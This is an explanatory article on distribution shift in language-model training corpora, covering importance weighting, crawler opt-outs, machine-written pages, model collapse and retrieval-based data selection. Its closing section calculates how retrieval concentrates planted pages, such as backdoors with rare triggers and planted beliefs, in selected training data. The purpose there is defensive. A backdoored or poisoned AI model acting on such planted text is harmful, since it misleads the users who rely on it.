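A corpus without planted text or propaganda can still prepare a model badly for uses that web pages seldom cover. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) compared the websites behind three open corpora with the tasks people give to chatbots, and concluded that much of the text may not suit those tasks. What differs between the crawl and the use determines how much of this distribution shift developers can correct with importance weights.

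### What can change

Call the input *x*, which might be a web page or a user's question, and the right answer *y*. The probability of meeting a particular pair is

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x)

where p(x) is how common the input is and p(y|x) is the chance that *y* is the right answer to it.

In *covariate shift*, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. Suppose a developer trains a program to mark web pages that describe an electrical hazard in a household appliance. Most of the crawled pages are forum posts, but customers also run the program on instruction manuals. A frayed cable is a hazard whether a forum post or a manual describes it. The developer can correct for this shift with unlabelled data, because they can count the manuals that customers submit without knowing which describe a hazard.

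In *label shift*, the share of each answer, p(y), changes, while pages with a given answer look the same as before, so p(x|y) stays constant. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the pages that AI wrote and 5% of the pages that people wrote. If AI wrote 2% of the pages in an early crawl, only 27% of the flagged pages are really AI-written. If AI wrote 20% of a later crawl, the figure is 82%. The developer can work out the new share, π, without labelling any pages from the later crawl. If the detector flags 22% of them, then

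0.90π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.22

and π is 0.20. But newer AI models may write differently. If the detector caught only 60% of their pages, it would flag 16% of the crawl, and the developer would put the share at 13% instead of 20%.

In *concept shift*, p(y|x) changes. C4 contains only pages from April 2019, so a model trained on nothing else would probably name Theresa May if someone asked who Britain's prime minister was. People still ask the question in the same words, but the right answer has changed. Somebody has to supply current answers to reveal the change, because the unlabelled questions would be the same whoever was prime minister.

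These shifts often occur together. A developer who corrects for covariate shift assumes that p(y|x) hasn't changed, and needs at least a few labelled examples from the intended use to check that.

### Weighting documents to match the use

The usual correction for covariate shift is *importance weighting*. Each crawled document gets the weight

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_crawl(x)

so that documents of a kind that is more common in use than in the crawl count for more. Averaging over the crawl with these weights gives the average in use, because p_crawl(x) cancels:

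Σ p_crawl(x) × w(x) × error(x) = Σ p_use(x) × error(x)

Suppose the crawl of appliance pages is 90% forum posts and 10% manuals, while customers submit equal numbers of each. The program makes mistakes on 5% of the posts and 20% of the manuals.

| | Forum posts | Manuals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the crawl | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Share of the use | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Weight | 0.56 | 5 | |
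| Error rate | 5% | 20% | |
| Contribution to error on the crawl | 4.5% | 2.0% | 6.5% |
| Contribution to error in use | 2.5% | 10.0% | 12.5% |

An unweighted test on crawled pages would give an error rate of 6.5%, about half the 12.5% that customers would experience. Applying the weights to the same test pages gives the correct rate.

The weighted estimate is noisier, because half of it depends on a tenth of the documents. A common measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*,

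n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

In a test set of 900 posts and 100 manuals, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000²/2,778, or about 360, so by this measure the 1,000 documents are about as informative as 360 drawn directly from the use. For estimating this program's error rate, they are only as informative as about 265, because most of the errors in use are on manuals and the test set has only 100 of those.

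Developers can use the same weights in training, so that the model's mistake on a manual counts nine times as much as its mistake on a forum post. A planted or mislabelled manual then also has nine times the influence of a bad post. To counter a slant by giving trusted sources more weight, developers can use the same formula with their preferred mixture in place of p_use(x), but any errors in those sources also gain influence.

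### Pages that the crawl doesn't contain

Weighting fails when the crawl has no pages of a kind that appears in use, because p_crawl(x) is then zero and the formula divides by it. Suppose customers submit 40% posts, 40% manuals and 20% safety recall notices, and the crawl contains no recall notices. The posts and manuals contribute 2 and 8 percentage points to the error in use. The notices could contribute anything from 0 to 20 points, so the total error is between 10% and 30%, and no weighting of the crawl can narrow that range.

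Having very few pages is nearly as bad. If only one of the 1,000 test documents were a recall notice, its weight would be 200, and the program's result on it would move the estimated error by 20 percentage points.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many pages in Common Crawl contain AI-written text, using a more elaborate version of the label-shift correction on a sample of 5.1 million pages. To compare government sites with commercial ones fairly, it reweights both to the same mixture of languages, page lengths and positions in the web's network of links. But the combinations that occur on .gov sites cover only 22.5% of that mixture, and those on .edu sites only 16.6%. For the remaining combinations, the estimates rely on the model's predictions.

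A crawl also has no pages about events after it ended. The corpora that Longpre and colleagues studied ended in April 2019, February 2023 and June 2023. Giving the newest pages more weight helps with subjects that change gradually, but it can't add information about an election held after the crawl ended. The overall mix of pages on the web changes more slowly. Between January 2019 and August 2026, the share of pages entirely in English fell from 39.0% to 35.9%, and the share with at least 300 words rose from 49.1% to 54.3%, according to Visokay and colleagues.

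### Sites that close to crawlers

Other pages are missing because their owners refuse crawlers. Longpre and colleagues used archived copies of robots.txt files to track restrictions on 14,000 domains month by month. In the year to April 2024, sites holding over 28% of the tokens in C4's most critical sources became fully restricted, meaning that they barred at least one major AI developer or web archive from all their pages. Other crawlers could often still access them. Among C4's 2,000 largest sites, those that barred OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens, and those that barred Common Crawl held 13.3%. Small sites rarely barred anyone, so the restricted share of C4 as a whole was only about 5%.

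More recent counts are by site instead of by token, so they can't be compared directly with the 28%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the million most visited websites in September 2025. They found that 10.6% barred OpenAI's training crawler and 9.5% barred Common Crawl's. Among the top thousand sites, 25.2% barred OpenAI's.

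Ordinary sites opt out much less often. For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Many of the owners had probably never thought about it, since default settings of shop platforms and hosting companies accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones. If a big platform changed its default, thousands of shops could disappear from new corpora or return to them, regardless of what was on their pages.

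Lawenda also checked a random sample of domains from Slovakia's official register. A list of Slovak sites taken from Common Crawl missed about a third of the opt-outs, because it leaves out sites that block Common Crawl's crawler. A developer who looks only at the crawl will therefore underestimate how much is missing.

Blocking can skew a crawl towards less reliable news sites. According to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 55.4% of the news outlets that the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check considers highly factual blocked OpenAI's crawler, against 3.7% of those it rates low. If a developer started with equal numbers of pages from both groups and lost pages at these rates, the highly factual outlets would supply only 32% of the remaining pages. Weighting their pages by about 1.6 and the low-rated outlets' pages by about 0.7 would restore the balance.

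Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that highly factual news outlets supplied 0.46% of the tokens in FineWeb's 2020 release and 0.26% in its 2025 release. Blocking of crawlers by news outlets is a likely cause, though Bouchaud and Ramaciotti didn't separate it from other changes in the crawl. Weighting these outlets' text by 1.8 would restore their 2020 share, but only by repeating text from those that still admit crawlers. Outlets that depend on subscriptions may be more likely to block crawlers, and weighting can't replace their missing reporting.

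Although FineWeb has lost news content, the share of its tokens that a classifier rates as educational has risen from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then.

Older corpora still contain some of the text that owners now withhold. In a sample from popular domains, over 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that Common Crawl is now barred from crawling. Developers can keep these copies, which become more out of date each year, or delete them to respect the owners' current wishes and lose about a fifth of that older educational text.

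Opting out will soon take less effort. In late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would honour a shared signal in robots.txt (Cooper, 2026, *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*). Until now, site owners have had to write a rule for each company's crawler. Anthropic has started work on the signal, Microsoft plans to honour it from February 2027, and Google aims to do so in 2027 (TechRadar, *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan*). The signal records an owner's preference about training but doesn't stop crawlers from fetching a page, so Common Crawl could still include pages whose owners have opted out. Developers would have to check for the signal themselves.

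Crawlers also miss pages on sites that haven't opted out. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) tested 10,000 websites with four browser configurations. Depending on the configuration, 7% to 15% of sites returned a soft block, in which the site responds but withholds its normal content. Bot detection caused 82% of these blocks. Blocking depended on the company that delivers a site's pages, not on the site's popularity, so sampling popular and obscure sites separately wouldn't fix the loss.

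### Kinds of writing that filters remove

Filters can cause a larger shift than the crawl. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, FineWeb's pipeline kept 0.3% of real technical documentation and 8.7% of unfiltered web pages. If the appliance manuals pass at 0.3% and the forum posts at 8.7%, the manuals' share falls from 10% to about 0.4%, and each manual needs a weight of 131 to raise that share to half. A test set of 1,000 filtered documents would contain about four manuals and have an effective sample size of 15.

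If filtering has left only four manuals in the training data, giving them more weight would mostly teach the model the peculiarities of those four. The developer should instead go back to the unfiltered crawl and filter the manuals by different rules.

Filters that remove offensive or undesirable text can cause a similar problem. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite earlier research showing that some of these filters remove a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities. A model trained on the filtered data then has fewer examples of how these people write, although they are among its users.

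### Pages written by machines

AI-written pages are now a large part of the crawl. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI had generated or edited text on about 24% of pages in August 2026, counting only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Pew's estimate of 35% is higher partly because it leaves out older pages and other languages.

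The share depends heavily on the kind of page.

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .org sites | 14.6% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Most central sites in the web's network of links | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |

In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) counted websites on which most of the prose is machine-written. Such sites rose from 2.0% of their Common Crawl sample in late 2022 to 20.9% in the first seven months of 2026. They call this a lower bound, since their detector misses text from the newest models. They judged only pages that had passed quality rules designed for training data, so those rules let a lot of machine-written text through.

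Deleting everything that a detector flags as machine-written would also delete some human writing. In an example from He and Govindan, 5% of websites are mostly machine-written. A detector that caught all of them but also flagged 1% of the other sites would be wrong about roughly one in six of the sites it flagged. By combining the scores of 15 pages from each site, they cut the false-positive rate to 0.12%. One of the sites still wrongly flagged hosts the Bible. The Bible appears so often in training data that models can easily predict its wording, and the detector treats predictable text as machine-written.

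Other remedies cause shifts of their own. Using only pages from before 2022 avoids nearly all AI text but leaves out later events. Giving central sites more weight lowers the share of AI text, but it also reduces the influence of small businesses, local organisations and individuals with personal sites, many of whom still write their own pages.

### Training on a model's own output

Developers worry about machine-written pages partly because a model trained on them learns from earlier models. *Model collapse* is the gradual loss of quality and variety when each generation of a model trains on the output of the one before. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) credits the concept to Shumailov and colleagues, who published their best-known paper on it in 2024.

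The simplest case is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Draw *n* numbers from a curve with variance σ², fit a new curve to them, draw *n* numbers from the new curve, and so on. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean, *m*. The numbers lie a little closer to *m* than to the true mean, *μ*, because *m* was calculated from them:

average of (x − m)² = average of (x − μ)² − (m − μ)²

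On average, the first term on the right is σ² and the second is σ²/*n*. Each round therefore multiplies the expected variance by

1 − 1/n

With *n* = 100, the expected variance left after 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. A typical run keeps less than that, about 13%, because a few runs that keep much more raise the average.

Rare facts can be lost in a similar way. If a fact appears, on average, in one of every 1,000 documents a model generates, a sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of not containing it. A model trained only on a sample without the fact can't learn it, and neither can later models if each is trained only on the previous one's output.

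This calculation assumes that each generation discards all earlier data. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) cites a reply from 2024, which showed that errors can stay within a fixed limit if developers keep the real data and add the synthetic data to it. The normal distribution shows why. Suppose every round adds 100 new samples to a growing pool and fits the curve to the whole pool. By round *k* the pool is *k* times as large, and the newest samples make up only a *k*th of it, so the expected variance shrinks by a factor of just

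1 − 1/(n × k²)

These losses shrink so quickly that multiplying all the factors together still leaves about 98% of the variance, however many rounds there are.

| Data for each fit (*n* = 100) | Expected variance left |
|---|---|
| 100 samples from the last curve | 37% after 100 rounds, and eventually none |
| 99 from the last curve, 1 new real one | Levels off at 66% |
| 90 from the last curve, 10 new real ones | Levels off at 95% |
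| All earlier data plus 100 new samples | Stays above 98% |

The thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable for normal distributions when synthetic data replaces real data. It also finds that keeping even 1% real data makes a qualitative difference.

*Context Collapse* (2026), however, describes a proof of *strong model collapse*, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving any further. This is compatible with the result about keeping real data, because real data can prevent errors from growing even if a constant share of synthetic data prevents them from shrinking towards zero as the corpus grows. The second effect could be expensive for a developer who pays for a larger corpus to get a better model.

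Average scores may also hide the damage. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* examined a version of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on accumulated synthetic data. On school mathematics problems, the training tended to strengthen skills the model already had and weaken those it had barely learned.

The web is closer to the accumulating case than to the replacing one. Archives keep old pages, and an estimated three quarters of the pages in the latest crawl contain no AI text, after correction for detector errors. People also choose which AI text to publish and often add facts the model didn't have. Complete collapse like that in the simple example therefore seems unlikely in the near future. But if the share of pages with AI text kept growing by 8.1 percentage points a year, it would reach half by late 2029, and new human writing would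 be an ever smaller part of what developers collect. A slower loss of rare facts and unusual styles is more plausible, and developers would notice it only if they tested for those separately.

### Testing for shift

Developers normally hold back some documents from training and test the model on them. If they choose these documents at random, the test set has the same mix as the training data and won't reveal any shift. Holding documents back by date and by source works better. A developer could train on pages fetched up to June, then test separately on those from July, August and September. If the loss rises from month to month, newer pages are becoming less like the training data. Holding back entire websites shows how well the model performs on sources that weren't in its training data.

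A developer can directly compare the crawl with the documents the model will be used on by training a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier needs equal numbers of documents from each, labeled only by source. If its accuracy on new documents is no better than 50%, it has found no difference. In the appliance example, the best strategy is to guess that every manual comes from the documents the model will be used on and every forum post comes from the crawl, which is right 70% of the time.

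The classifier also supplies the importance weights. If it gives a document probability *c* of coming from the use, the weight is

w(x) = c / (1 − c)

For a manual, *c* is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 0.83, and the weight is 5, as before. This works even if nobody has sorted the documents into kinds. But the classifier may use differences that don't matter, such as leftover page menus that appear only in the crawl, and then the weights will be wrong. It also can't detect concept shift, because it isn't given the right answers.

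For that, the developer needs labelled examples from the use, and should calculate the error separately for each *slice*, such as manuals or posts. Suppose the error in use turns out to be 16%, although the weighted estimate was 12.5%. The error on posts is still 5%, but on manuals it has risen from 20% to 27%. The increase over the 6.5% measured on the crawl has two parts:

16% − 6.5% = 6 points from the mix + 3.5 points from the manuals

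With only 100 labelled manuals, the standard error would be about 4 points, so a developer would want several hundred before trusting the rise from 20% to 27%.

Visokay and colleagues used a similar calculation to explain the spread of AI text. Of the 21.7-point rise in its share since December 2021, 15.7 points came from growth within the two least central groups of sites, and only 1.4 from those groups becoming a larger part of the crawl. Changing the weights of the groups would therefore have removed little of the increase. In the appliance example, weights correct for the 6 points that come from the mix. The other 3.5 points may have arisen because manufacturers now describe hazards differently or because a safety standard has changed. The developer will have to read some of the new manuals to find out.

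## Retrieving pages to prepare a model for a task

A developer who has too few appliance manuals can search the crawl for more. A few hundred manuals that customers have already submitted are enough to search with, even if nobody has labeled which ones describe a hazard. Unlike importance weights, retrieval-based selection can add new manuals to the training data.

The extra training gives the model a *prior*, meaning the assumptions built into it before it is trained on any labelled examples of a task. In British manuals, for instance, "earth" usually means an electrical connection. A model trained on thousands of these manuals has already picked this up, so it can probably learn to spot hazards from fewer labelled examples.

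Most selection programs find items like the examples by comparing *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts or pictures so that similar items get similar lists. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

### Searching the web for pictures

Li, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Internet Explorer*, applied the idea to image models. Their program starts with a small collection of unlabelled pictures, such as photographs of cats and dogs, and looks for similar ones on Google Images. It takes its search terms from the 146,347 nouns in WordNet, a database of English words, and at first picks them at random. Each round then goes as follows:

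1. The program picks 256 nouns, has a small language model add a description to each (as in "baby duck"), and downloads up to 100 pictures per query.
2. It scores each picture by its average similarity to the 15 closest pictures in the target collection.
3. It trains the image model on the new pictures, some earlier ones and the target collection. The model learns to match two altered copies of the same picture, which requires no labels.
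4. It saves the better-scoring half of the new pictures for later rounds.
5. It scores each noun by its ten best pictures and predicts scores for untried nouns from those of nouns with similar meanings. The 250 most promising nouns then get 80% of the next round's queries.

Only 0.3% of the nouns refer to cats, dogs or their wild relatives, but pets made up most of the downloads by the third round. A full run took 30 to 40 hours on one graphics processor and collected about a million pictures.

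The researchers then tested how well a simple classifier could label the target pictures using the trained model's features. They compared the result with those from random searching and from CLIP, a general image model trained on 400 million captioned pictures.

| Target pictures | Before searching | Random queries | Directed queries | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 39.9% | 39.6% | 54.4% | 57.1% |
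| Food | 78.3% | 77.0% | 82.2% | 86.4% |
| Cats and dogs | 85.3% | 85.6% | 89.6% | 88.4% |
| Everyday objects | 58.0% | 70.2% | 80.1% | 86.7% |
| Satellite images | 52.5% | 54.3% | 54.1% | 44.9% |

Random queries slightly lowered accuracy on birds and food, so adding more web pictures doesn't always help. Directed queries helped a lot on birds and everyday objects but did no better than random ones on satellite images. The researchers had written phrases such as "a satellite photo of" and added them to every query for that collection, including the random ones, and those phrases may have steered the searches more than the rest of the query did.

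The way the program measures similarity also matters. When Li, Brown and colleagues scored pictures by the single closest target picture instead of the closest 15, the food search began to favour zebras and books, because the food collection contained a few odd pictures. They also tried searching without words, retrieving the million or so pictures closest to the target collection from LAION-5B, a huge list of captioned web images. A model trained on these pictures scored 81.6% on cats and dogs, against 87.0% with word searches. They suspect that the closest pictures were too similar to the target to teach the model much.

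### Ranking a crawl against example tasks

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), by researchers at Apple, describes a similar method for text called *benchmark-targeted ranking*, or BETR, which uses a crawl that the developer already has. The examples are questions from *benchmarks*, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. The researchers used each benchmark's practice questions and kept the test questions for measuring the result.

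They computed embeddings for more than 14,000 questions and a random sample of ten million web documents, then ranked all the documents by similarity to each question. Each document's score was its best rank for any question. To reach the top 10%, a document had to be among the 200 closest (the top 0.002%) for at least one question. Even the highest-ranked documents were only loose matches, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5.

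Comparing billions of documents with every question would take too much computation, so the researchers trained FastText, a simple and fast text classifier, to predict which documents belong to the top 10%. They ran it over the whole crawl and kept the highest-scoring documents until they had 10% of the tokens.

BETR did better than the more obvious approach of training the classifier to tell benchmark questions from web pages and keeping the pages it mistakes for questions. The model trained on BETR's selection averaged 62.3% on ten benchmarks, against 59.7% with the other approach. The other approach's classifier was right 99.5% of the time, but it had probably learned what a test question looks like, which is a poor guide to whether a web page would help to answer one.

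The researchers trained more than 500 models of different sizes to measure the gains. With BETR aimed at the ten benchmarks, a model needed 36% to 55% of the computing it needed with the best existing filters to reach the same accuracy, and about 21% of what it needed without filtering. The largest models, which had 7 billion parameters and were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, averaged 63.3% without filtering, 64.8% with the quality classifier from DCLM and 66.5% with BETR.

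BETR helped with some skills far more than others. Without filtering, a model would need about ten times as much computing to match BETR's results on easy school science questions, but only 1.8 times as much on Winogrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. The researchers suggest that selection works best when the useful information is concentrated in particular documents, as facts about magnets are, rather than spread across all kinds of text, as pronouns are.

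The choice of questions strongly affects the model. The table shows results for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 140 billion tokens each. MMLU and TriviaQA test knowledge, while HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

| Questions used as the target | MMLU | TriviaQA | HellaSwag | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU only | 53.0% | 25.3% | 50.8% | 56.9% |
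| TriviaQA only | 42.2% | 48.8% | 50.4% | 58.7% |
| HellaSwag only | 28.7% | 15.6% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| All ten benchmarks | 48.9% | 40.4% | 59.9% | 62.3% |

The model aimed at HellaSwag scored little better on MMLU than the 25% expected from guessing. Its average was also below the 56.0% that a model of this size reached without selection.

The best share of the crawl to keep depends on how much computing the developer can afford. Among the shares that the researchers tried, 3% worked best for small training runs, 10% for medium ones and 30% for the largest. They fitted the formula

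*F* = 0.00004 × *C*^0.25

where *F* is the percentage of tokens to keep and *C* is the number of arithmetic operations in training. Ten thousand times as much computing therefore calls for ten times as large a share. If the formula held indefinitely, it would recommend keeping everything at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, but that is more than 6,000 times the largest run behind the fit, and the researchers don't claim that it extends so far.

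Their analysis also assumes that a developer never runs out of text. The top 10% of Nemotron-CC, one of the two corpora they used, contains only 630 billion tokens, while leading models are trained on 15 trillion or more. A developer training at that scale would have to repeat the selected pages more than 20 times or accept lower-ranked ones.

### Choosing again at every training step

BETR ranks the documents once, before training starts. But a document that would help a new model may be useless to one that has already learned its contents. *OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses documents again at every step of training.

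Like BETR, it starts by comparing embeddings of benchmark questions and corpus documents. The closest documents form a *proxy* set, which stands in for the task. Wang and colleagues use these documents instead of the questions because the questions are so unlike the corpus that they give an unstable signal.

At each step, the program takes a small batch of candidate texts and estimates how much each one would help. The score of a candidate *z* is

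*U*(*z*) ≈ *η*⟨*u*, *g*⟩ − *η*²⟨*u*, *G*⟩

Here *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and *u* is the direction in which training on *z* would move the model's parameters. The vector *g* points in the direction that reduces the loss on the proxy documents, and *G* is the sum of the directions of the candidates already chosen. The angle brackets measure how closely two directions agree. A candidate therefore scores well if training on it would improve the model on task-like text, but loses some of that score if the chosen candidates would have the same effect.

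Instead of always taking the highest scores, the program draws candidates at random with probabilities proportional to

exp(*U*(*z*)/*τ*)

where *τ* controls how strongly the scores count. If one candidate's score exceeds another's by *τ*, the program is about 2.7 times as likely to draw it. This keeps some variety in the training data and reduces the effect of errors in the scores.

Wang and colleagues report that models trained this way on 30 billion tokens from FineWeb scored an average of 2.2 percentage points higher on ten benchmarks than models trained on randomly selected text. Scoring the candidates increased the compute used by 4.7%. When they continued training Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on scientific text, half a billion selected tokens produced a better model than all three billion. But the method discards half of the candidates, so training on 30 billion tokens requires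 about 60 billion candidate tokens, which matters to developers who are short of good data.

### Training for a single input

Hardt and Sun (2023), in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, narrow selection further by retrieving new training data for every input. They computed embeddings for the 210 million text sequences in the Pile, an open corpus that includes web pages, books, program code and parliamentary debates. When an input arrives, their system finds the 20 to 50 most similar sequences, which takes a little over a second. It then trains the model on each sequence in turn, closest first, taking one *gradient step* (a small adjustment of the parameters) per sequence, or several if the text is long. After processing the input, the system restores the original parameters.

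Training on the neighbours from farthest to closest worked much worse than training from closest to farthest, even though the model then saw the most relevant text last. Hardt and Sun suggest that a large first step on the most relevant text gives the model a better starting point for the rest.

They measured the results in *bits per byte*, the average amount of information the model still needs to predict each byte of text, so lower is better. They compared the method with putting the neighbours into the prompt without any training, and with training the model on the first half of the input itself. The table shows results with 50 neighbours for GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters.

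| Text | Unchanged model | Neighbours in the prompt | Trained on first half of input | Trained on neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Pile | 1.07 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 0.85 |
| Program code | 1.95 | 1.88 | 1.29 | 0.51 |
| European Parliament debates | 1.96 | 1.96 | 2.13 | 1.15 |
| Wikipedia | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 0.81 |
| BookCorpus2 (books) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Training on neighbours helped most with text that was rare in GPT-2's training data, such as program code, and slightly worsened results on one collection of books. The comparison with prompting is weak evidence about current models, because GPT-2's prompt holds only about 1,000 tokens and nobody had trained it to use retrieved text.

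*Reproducibility Report* (Zhou, Lindqvist and Li, 2025) repeated part of the experiment with 20 neighbours. The table gives bits per byte after training as a percentage of the value before, so anything above 100% means the model got worse.

| Model | Code, original (50) | Code, repeat (20) | Parliament, original (50) | Parliament, repeat (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 36% | 51% | 59% | 68% |
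| GPT-2 Large, 774 million | 26% | 27% | 59% | 65% |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 75% | 73% | 101% | 113% |

GPT-Neo's developers had already trained it on the whole Pile, so the neighbours retrieved for it contained little that was new to it. Extra training steps can do such a model more harm than good. A newer model built on Alibaba's Qwen did improve, and its score on mathematical text, where lower is better, fell to 78% of its original value. However, the model's developers haven't disclosed whether its training data included the Pile.

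Zhou and colleagues confirmed the main finding but didn't test the order of the neighbours or the comparison with other methods. They also found the method slow. On an older graphics card, the smallest model took about 13 seconds for each Wikipedia input and 12 minutes for each book. Such delays would be unacceptable in a chatbot but might be fine for an overnight job.

### Gains mostly stay on the target

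If retrieval teaches a model a subject, one might hope that the model also gets better at related tasks. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, looked for such an effect with a much simpler measure of similarity. They counted how often each word appears in a set of benchmarks and in the corpus, ignoring word order and meaning, and calculated the *cross-entropy*

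*H* = −Σ *Q*(*w*) log₂ *P*(*w*)

where *Q*(*w*) is the share of the benchmarks' words that are the word *w*, and *P*(*w*) is its share in the corpus. Suppose "magnet" makes up 1% of the words in a science test. If its share of the corpus doubles, its logarithm rises by one bit and *H* falls by 0.01 bits, as long as the other shares barely change. The lower *H* is, the more closely the corpus matches the vocabulary of the benchmarks.

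The researchers ranked documents by how much removing each one would change *H* and kept the best 20%. They selected for seven benchmarks and used four others to test whether the gains carried over. They compared this method with random selection and with DSIR, an older method that samples documents using importance weights based on words and short phrases. The table shows average scores for models trained on 70 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu.

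| Benchmarks and model size | Random | DSIR | Word-matching filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven targeted, 1.34 billion parameters | 59.1% | 60.2% | 61.9% |
| Seven targeted, 3.33 billion | 62.8% | 62.8% | 64.6% |
| Four others, 1.34 billion | 42.6% | 41.1% | 43.4% |
| Four others, 3.33 billion | 44.9% | 43.4% | 45.6% |

On the targeted benchmarks, the word-matching filter beat random selection by 2.7 points for the smaller model and 1.8 points for the larger one. On the other benchmarks, it gained only 0.8 points, which could be due to chance, at least for the smaller model. DSIR had the same target but scored about 1.5 points below random selection on the other benchmarks at both model sizes. Kim and colleagues also tested BETR with the same seven targets and found that it raised scores on the targeted benchmarks but lowered them on the others.

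A filter that only counts words can't detect whether a page explains magnets correctly. It still raised scores and mostly beat BETR on the targeted benchmarks, which suggests that part of retrieval's benefit comes from making the model familiar with a test's vocabulary. Kim and colleagues describe their gains as an upper limit because they took the word counts from the tests they then used for scoring. For a real task, a developer has only a sample of the inputs and can expect smaller gains.

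A broader target reduces the trade-off, as results from the largest models in the BETR experiments show. The experiments included a second group of 39 benchmarks, none of which overlapped with the first ten.

| Selection method | Average on the ten | Average on the 39 |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM's quality classifier | 64.8% | 46.3% |
| BETR aimed at the ten | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0% | 46.4% |

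Selecting data to target the ten benchmarks raised scores on them by 1.7 points but lowered scores on the other 39 by 2.1. Targeting the 39 didn't lower scores on either group, but it barely improved on the existing classifier. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* points out that developers who keep adjusting a filter until their favourite benchmarks improve are also targeting those benchmarks, only more slowly.

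### How retrieval concentrates planted pages

Suppose a crawl contains a billion pages, 250 of them planted, and a developer retrieves the 1% most similar to the target task. If the planted pages are all about that task and are all retrieved, they make up 250 of ten million pages instead of 250 of a billion. Their share rises a hundredfold, from 0.000025% to 0.0025%.

If retrieval keeps a fraction *k* of all pages and a fraction *a* of the planted ones, it multiplies the number of planted pages by *a* and their share by *a*/*k*.

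| Planted pages in the top 1% | Number left | Change in share |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 250 | 100 times as large |
| A tenth of them | 25 | 10 times as large |
| 1%, the same as for other pages | 2 or 3 | None |

Retrieval therefore protects against planted text unrelated to the task but increases the share of planted text related to it. The danger of that increase depends on whether the harm comes from the number of planted pages or their share of the training data. For a simple backdoor with a rare trigger, the number seems to matter, so 250 pages would be about as dangerous after retrieval as before, and two or three would probably do nothing. If the share matters, as it may for planted text that makes a model worse in general, the same 250 pages could do far more harm after retrieval.

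For planted beliefs, the relevant figure is probably the planted share of all pages on the same question. Suppose the crawl also has 2,250 honest pages about whether spider plants harm cats, so that 10% of the pages on this question are planted. If retrieval keeps them all, the planted share is still 10%. If it keeps the 250 planted pages but only 500 honest ones, the share rises to 33%. That is still a problem, but the increase is far less than a hundredfold. Developers can check for such an increase by comparing the pages in the crawl with those in the selection for a few sensitive questions.

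The model is exposed to planted text only 250 times if the developer trains on each retrieved page once. Ten million pages is a small corpus, and a developer who goes through it four times will expose the model to planted text 1,000 times. The experiments with 250 documents don't show whether training on the same 250 planted pages four times has the same effect as training once on 1,000 different ones.

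Training on the neighbours of a single input concentrates text much more. If one of 20 neighbours is planted, it makes up about 5% of the training for that input, which is 200,000 times the share of all 250 planted pages in the crawl. But the system then restores the original parameters, so the damage is limited to inputs for which it retrieves such a page. Hardt and Sun suggest, but haven't tested, that developers could use their method against poisoning by retrieving neighbours from a trusted source to counteract what the model learned earlier.

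A smaller selection is also cheaper to inspect. If running a language model on a page costs a hundredth of a cent, checking all ten million retrieved pages would cost $1,000. A developer could therefore afford content checks that would be too expensive for a whole crawl. The developer could also limit the number of pages selected from any one site.

### Choosing the target, the mixture and the source

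The target should be as broad as the model's intended use. A developer whose program only looks for hazards in appliance manuals can target manuals and ignore a lower score on trivia, but one building a general assistant needs examples of many kinds of task. In the BETR experiments, scores on other benchmarks didn't improve as the number of targets rose from one to five, but they improved steadily after that. Either developer should hold back some kinds of task from the target for testing, because otherwise they won't notice what the model has lost.

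Developers should also look through the examples, since a few odd ones can misdirect the search, as the zebras did in the food experiment. Averaging over 15 neighbours solved that problem for pictures. For text, however, BETR did better when it rewarded documents close to any one question (62.2%) than when it rewarded those close to many questions on average (58.2%). Rewarding closeness to any one question relies on every example being good.

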